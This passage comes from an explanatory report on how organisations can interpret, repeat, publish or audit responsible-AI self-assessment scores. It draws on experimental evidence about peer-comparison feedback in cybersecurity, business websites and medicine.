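The order is debatable. If the agency has never tested for bias, it might do that first, because the system may already be treating a group unfairly, whereas drift may come later. Points are a poor guide to the order because the Australian formula doesn't weight practices by the harm they prevent.

The agency should also consider what it can do quickly. It could have somebody answering complaints within a week, while proper monitoring might take months to set up. In the meantime, recruiters could reread 25 randomly chosen rejections a week. If the system rejects 400 people a week, 10 of them because of the fault, the recruiters have a 92% chance of rereading at least one of the faulty rejections within four weeks.

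Peer figures are still useful for judging what is practical. If most similar companies have a practice, it is probably affordable, and a company without it will struggle to justify the omission to a customer.

### Whether a comparison leads to improvement

In experiments, researchers have shown firms or doctors how they compared with others. None of the experiments described here concerned AI safety, and all measured performance directly instead of asking participants to score themselves.

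The closest to AI safety is a cybersecurity experiment on 7,919 US organisations. He, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation*, used outgoing spam as a sign of weak security, because infected computers send most of it and outsiders can measure it. They divided the organisations at random into three equal groups:

- The first group received nothing.
- The second received private emails with its spam volume, its rank within its industry and the internet addresses that the spam came from.
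- The third received the same information, but the emails added that anyone could look up the results on a public website.

Over the next six months, the private reports had no clear effect, and the public ones reduced spam only among the worst quarter of spammers. By the paper's estimates, these organisations sent roughly a quarter less spam than similar ones in the first group. Brooks, in *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, puts the reduction at a third. The worst spammers that received private reports also seem to have cut back a little in the months right after each email, but this didn't last. The website had only 2,370 visitors, most of whom probably came from links in the emails, so organisations may have reacted more to the possibility of exposure than to exposure itself.

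Publishing AI self-assessments might not have the same effect. An organisation can raise a self-reported AI score by describing its security more generously, which wouldn't reduce its measured spam. Publicity would therefore encourage organisations to inflate their scores as well as improve their security.

*Understanding Security Vulnerability Awareness, Firm Incentives, and ICT Development in Pan-Asia* (Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, 2020) describes a later experiment with mixed results. The researchers sent security rankings to 631 of 1,262 firms in six Asian countries and regions. Spam fell according to one data source. The number of phishing sites, which trick visitors into giving away personal information, fell only among firms that didn't host websites for others.

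Benchmarks had even less effect on company websites. Adem, Kneller and Li (2023), in *Information Constraints and Technology Efficiency*, ran two trials in the UK, one with 813 distilling firms and one with 6,174 retailers. Randomly chosen firms received a report that compared their website's speed and search ranking with the average and the best in their industry, and suggested improvements. In the first trial, during the Covid-19 lockdowns, these firms' pages became fully usable about 0.2 seconds sooner than those of firms without a report, but most other measures barely changed. In the second trial, the reports had no meaningful effect.

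The reports may even have discouraged monitoring. Among distillers that had no website-monitoring software, about 20% of those without a report had adopted it six months later. The share was 8 percentage points lower among those that received a report. Adem and colleagues suggest that firms used the free report instead of the software. A company could make the same mistake with an AI benchmark by treating a yearly score as a substitute for monitoring its live systems.

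The evidence from medicine is more encouraging. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* reviewed 292 randomised trials in which health professionals, mostly doctors, received measurements of their own work. On average, feedback raised the share of cases handled as recommended by 6.2 percentage points, though the median improvement was 2.7. The effect was larger when performance started low. It was also larger when the feedback covered one person instead of a team, compared that person with top performers or a benchmark, or came with an action plan. Comparison with the average of all peers made no significant difference. The analysis of these features was exploratory, but it suggests that the agency should assign each gap to a named person, with a deadline and a budget, instead of circulating one score for the whole company.

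An average is a weak target partly because only about half the recipients of feedback fall short of it, as Gude, Brown and colleagues (2019) point out in *Clinical performance comparators in audit and feedback*. But poor performers may dismiss a very high target as unachievable, so the paper recommends fitting the comparison to the recipient. A company that scores 20 might aim for the practices of companies that score 50, as long as it deals with its most harmful gap first.

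*Moving the mean with feedback* (Linder, 2016) describes two trials that show how much the design of feedback can matter. In 47 US practices, doctors who received monthly comparisons with top performers cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing from 20% to 4%. The rate also fell in the control group, from 24% to 13%, so the comparisons account for only part of the drop. In England, heavily prescribing practices that received a letter from the Chief Medical Officer issued 127 antibiotic prescriptions per 1,000 people over the next six months, compared with 131 at similar practices that received no letter.

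Publicity may work less well on doctors than on spammers. *Clinician Job Satisfaction After Peer Comparison Feedback* contrasts a private comparison that changed doctors' behaviour with a public ranking that didn't change it and made them less satisfied with their jobs. But the public ranking used results that doctors couldn't fully control, so publicity may not have been the problem.

### Whether those above average slacken

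Good performers may relax when they learn they are ahead. Linder gives the example of doctors who order few back scans, discover their colleagues order more, and feel free to order more themselves. An AI team that scores above its industry average might similarly lose its monitoring budget.

The UK website trials provide only weak evidence of this. In the second trial, websites that were faster than average slowed down and the rest sped up, whether or not their firms had received a report. Retailers' fast websites slowed down slightly more if the retailer had received one, but the difference was at most 0.06 seconds and could be due to chance.

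Much of this pattern may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Linder retells a demonstration by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had military flight instructors throw coins at a target behind their backs. Those who did badly on the first throw generally improved on the second, and those who did well generally got worse, although nobody had given them feedback. A company with an unusually low AI score may likewise score higher next year only because this year's respondent was unusually strict.

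The owner of an AI benchmark would have to follow the same organisations over time to find out whether it helps them. Fifth Quadrant has published one round of results from its tool, and a single round can't show whether any participant improved. The company could start by asking the 34% of users that planned to monitor for drift whether they now do.

A better test would give half the participants their results immediately and the rest six months later. Outsiders would check both groups just before the second half received theirs. With 250 organisations, though, the share with a working drift process would have to differ by about 10 percentage points between the groups to be distinguishable from chance, and the average improvement in the medical trials was smaller than that.

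### Repeating the assessment

A company that repeats the assessment should put the same questions to the same people about the same AI systems. It should also keep the previous answers and evidence, with a note of how it settled doubtful cases. Otherwise it can't tell a change in its practices from a change in how someone described them.

Suppose the transport company's score rises from 39.8 to 47.3 in a year. Putting two planned safety practices into operation added 1.8 points, and introducing an explainability practice from scratch added 3.3. The other 2.3 points came from a new respondent, who marked three accountability practices as "implemented" where the previous respondent had chosen "planned". The company has therefore improved by about 5 points, not 7.5. If the respondent has to change, the old and new respondents should both complete the assessment once to show how far their judgements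 differ. When the company buys a new AI system, it should score itself with and without that system.

Linder recommends giving feedback frequently, but Cochrane found that, contrary to expectations, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. A company could reasonably repeat the full questionnaire once a year and use records such as drift results to check its most harmful gaps every month.

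Keeping the questions the same may be impossible if the benchmark's owner revises them. In October 2025, the official guidance behind the Australian tool changed from ten guardrails to six practices. According to the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), the revision removed redundant language and added AI developers to the intended audience. The Centre also says the new guidance keeps all the practices of the old standard. Fifth Quadrant considers the new guidance more prescriptive, with more emphasis on reviewing live systems, but doesn't say whether it has changed the tool's questions to match.

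Regrouping a benchmark's content can change a company's score even if the content and the company stay the same. Suppose a benchmark gives one point for each guardrail a company fully meets, and the company meets seven out of ten, or 70%. The benchmark's owner then regroups the guardrails under the six practices and gives one point for each practice fully met. If the three unmet guardrails all fall under one practice, the company meets five out of six, or 83%. If they fall under three different practices, it meets only three, or 50%.

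The company can keep a usable trend by answering both versions of the benchmark in the year it changes. Suppose it first scores 40 on the old version, then 46 on the old and 52 on the new in the year of the change, and later 55 on the new. It has gained 6 points and then 3, and the other 6 points between 40 and 55 come from the new questions. Adding the gains gives only a rough total, because a point may not represent the same improvement on both versions.

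### Keeping the score private, publishing it or commissioning an audit

The right choice depends mostly on who will rely on the result. The table applies this to ways the transport company and the staffing agency might use a score.

| Use | Who will rely on it | Harm if it is wrong | What an outsider could verify | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning next year's work | The company's managers | They spend money on the wrong gap | Nothing, and no outsider needs to | Keep it private |
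| Reporting to the board | Directors | They leave a serious risk in place | Any answer, if they ask for records | Keep it private, with spot checks |
| Reassuring users of a timetable chatbot | Passengers | Some miss a bus | The chatbot's answers, by trying it | Publish it |
| Selling a shortlisting service | Employers and job applicants | Good applicants lose the chance of a job | Very little without access to records | Commission an audit |

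Because of its cost, an audit makes most sense where a mistake could seriously harm people who can't check the system themselves. The agency could limit the cost by having an auditor examine only the controls that protect applicants in its shortlisting system. If it can't afford even that, it can show clients evidence for the most important answers and leave the total out of its advertising.

A company that publishes a score should state that it assessed itself, when it did so, which AI systems it covered, which version of the questionnaire it used, and where the comparison figures come from. The transport company might write:

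> We scored 40 out of 100 on the 2025 Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool in March 2026. The assessment covered our chatbot and recruitment system. No outsider has checked our answers. The average was 43 in a survey of 418 Australian organisations in April and May 2025.

Leaving out any of these details could mislead a customer. Without the first, a customer could mistake the score for an audit result, and without the scope, they might assume that it covers a system the company bought last month. It would also be fair to add that 15 of the 40 points are for plans. The company shouldn't advertise itself as "above the industry average", because its two-point lead over the transport companies and utilities in the survey is well within the margin of error.

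The company also has to correct a published score when it learns that the score is wrong. The defence contractor MORSECORP left its score in place for months after a consultant found a far lower one. According to *For Better or MORSE* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, no rule expressly required the contractor to update its score after an outside assessment, but its fraud settlement was the first based on a failure to do so. The firm also suggests that contractors consider having their lawyers commission outside assessments, so that the findings are harder to use against them in court. A company may have good reasons to keep an assessor's report confidential, but it should still withdraw a published score that the report contradicts.
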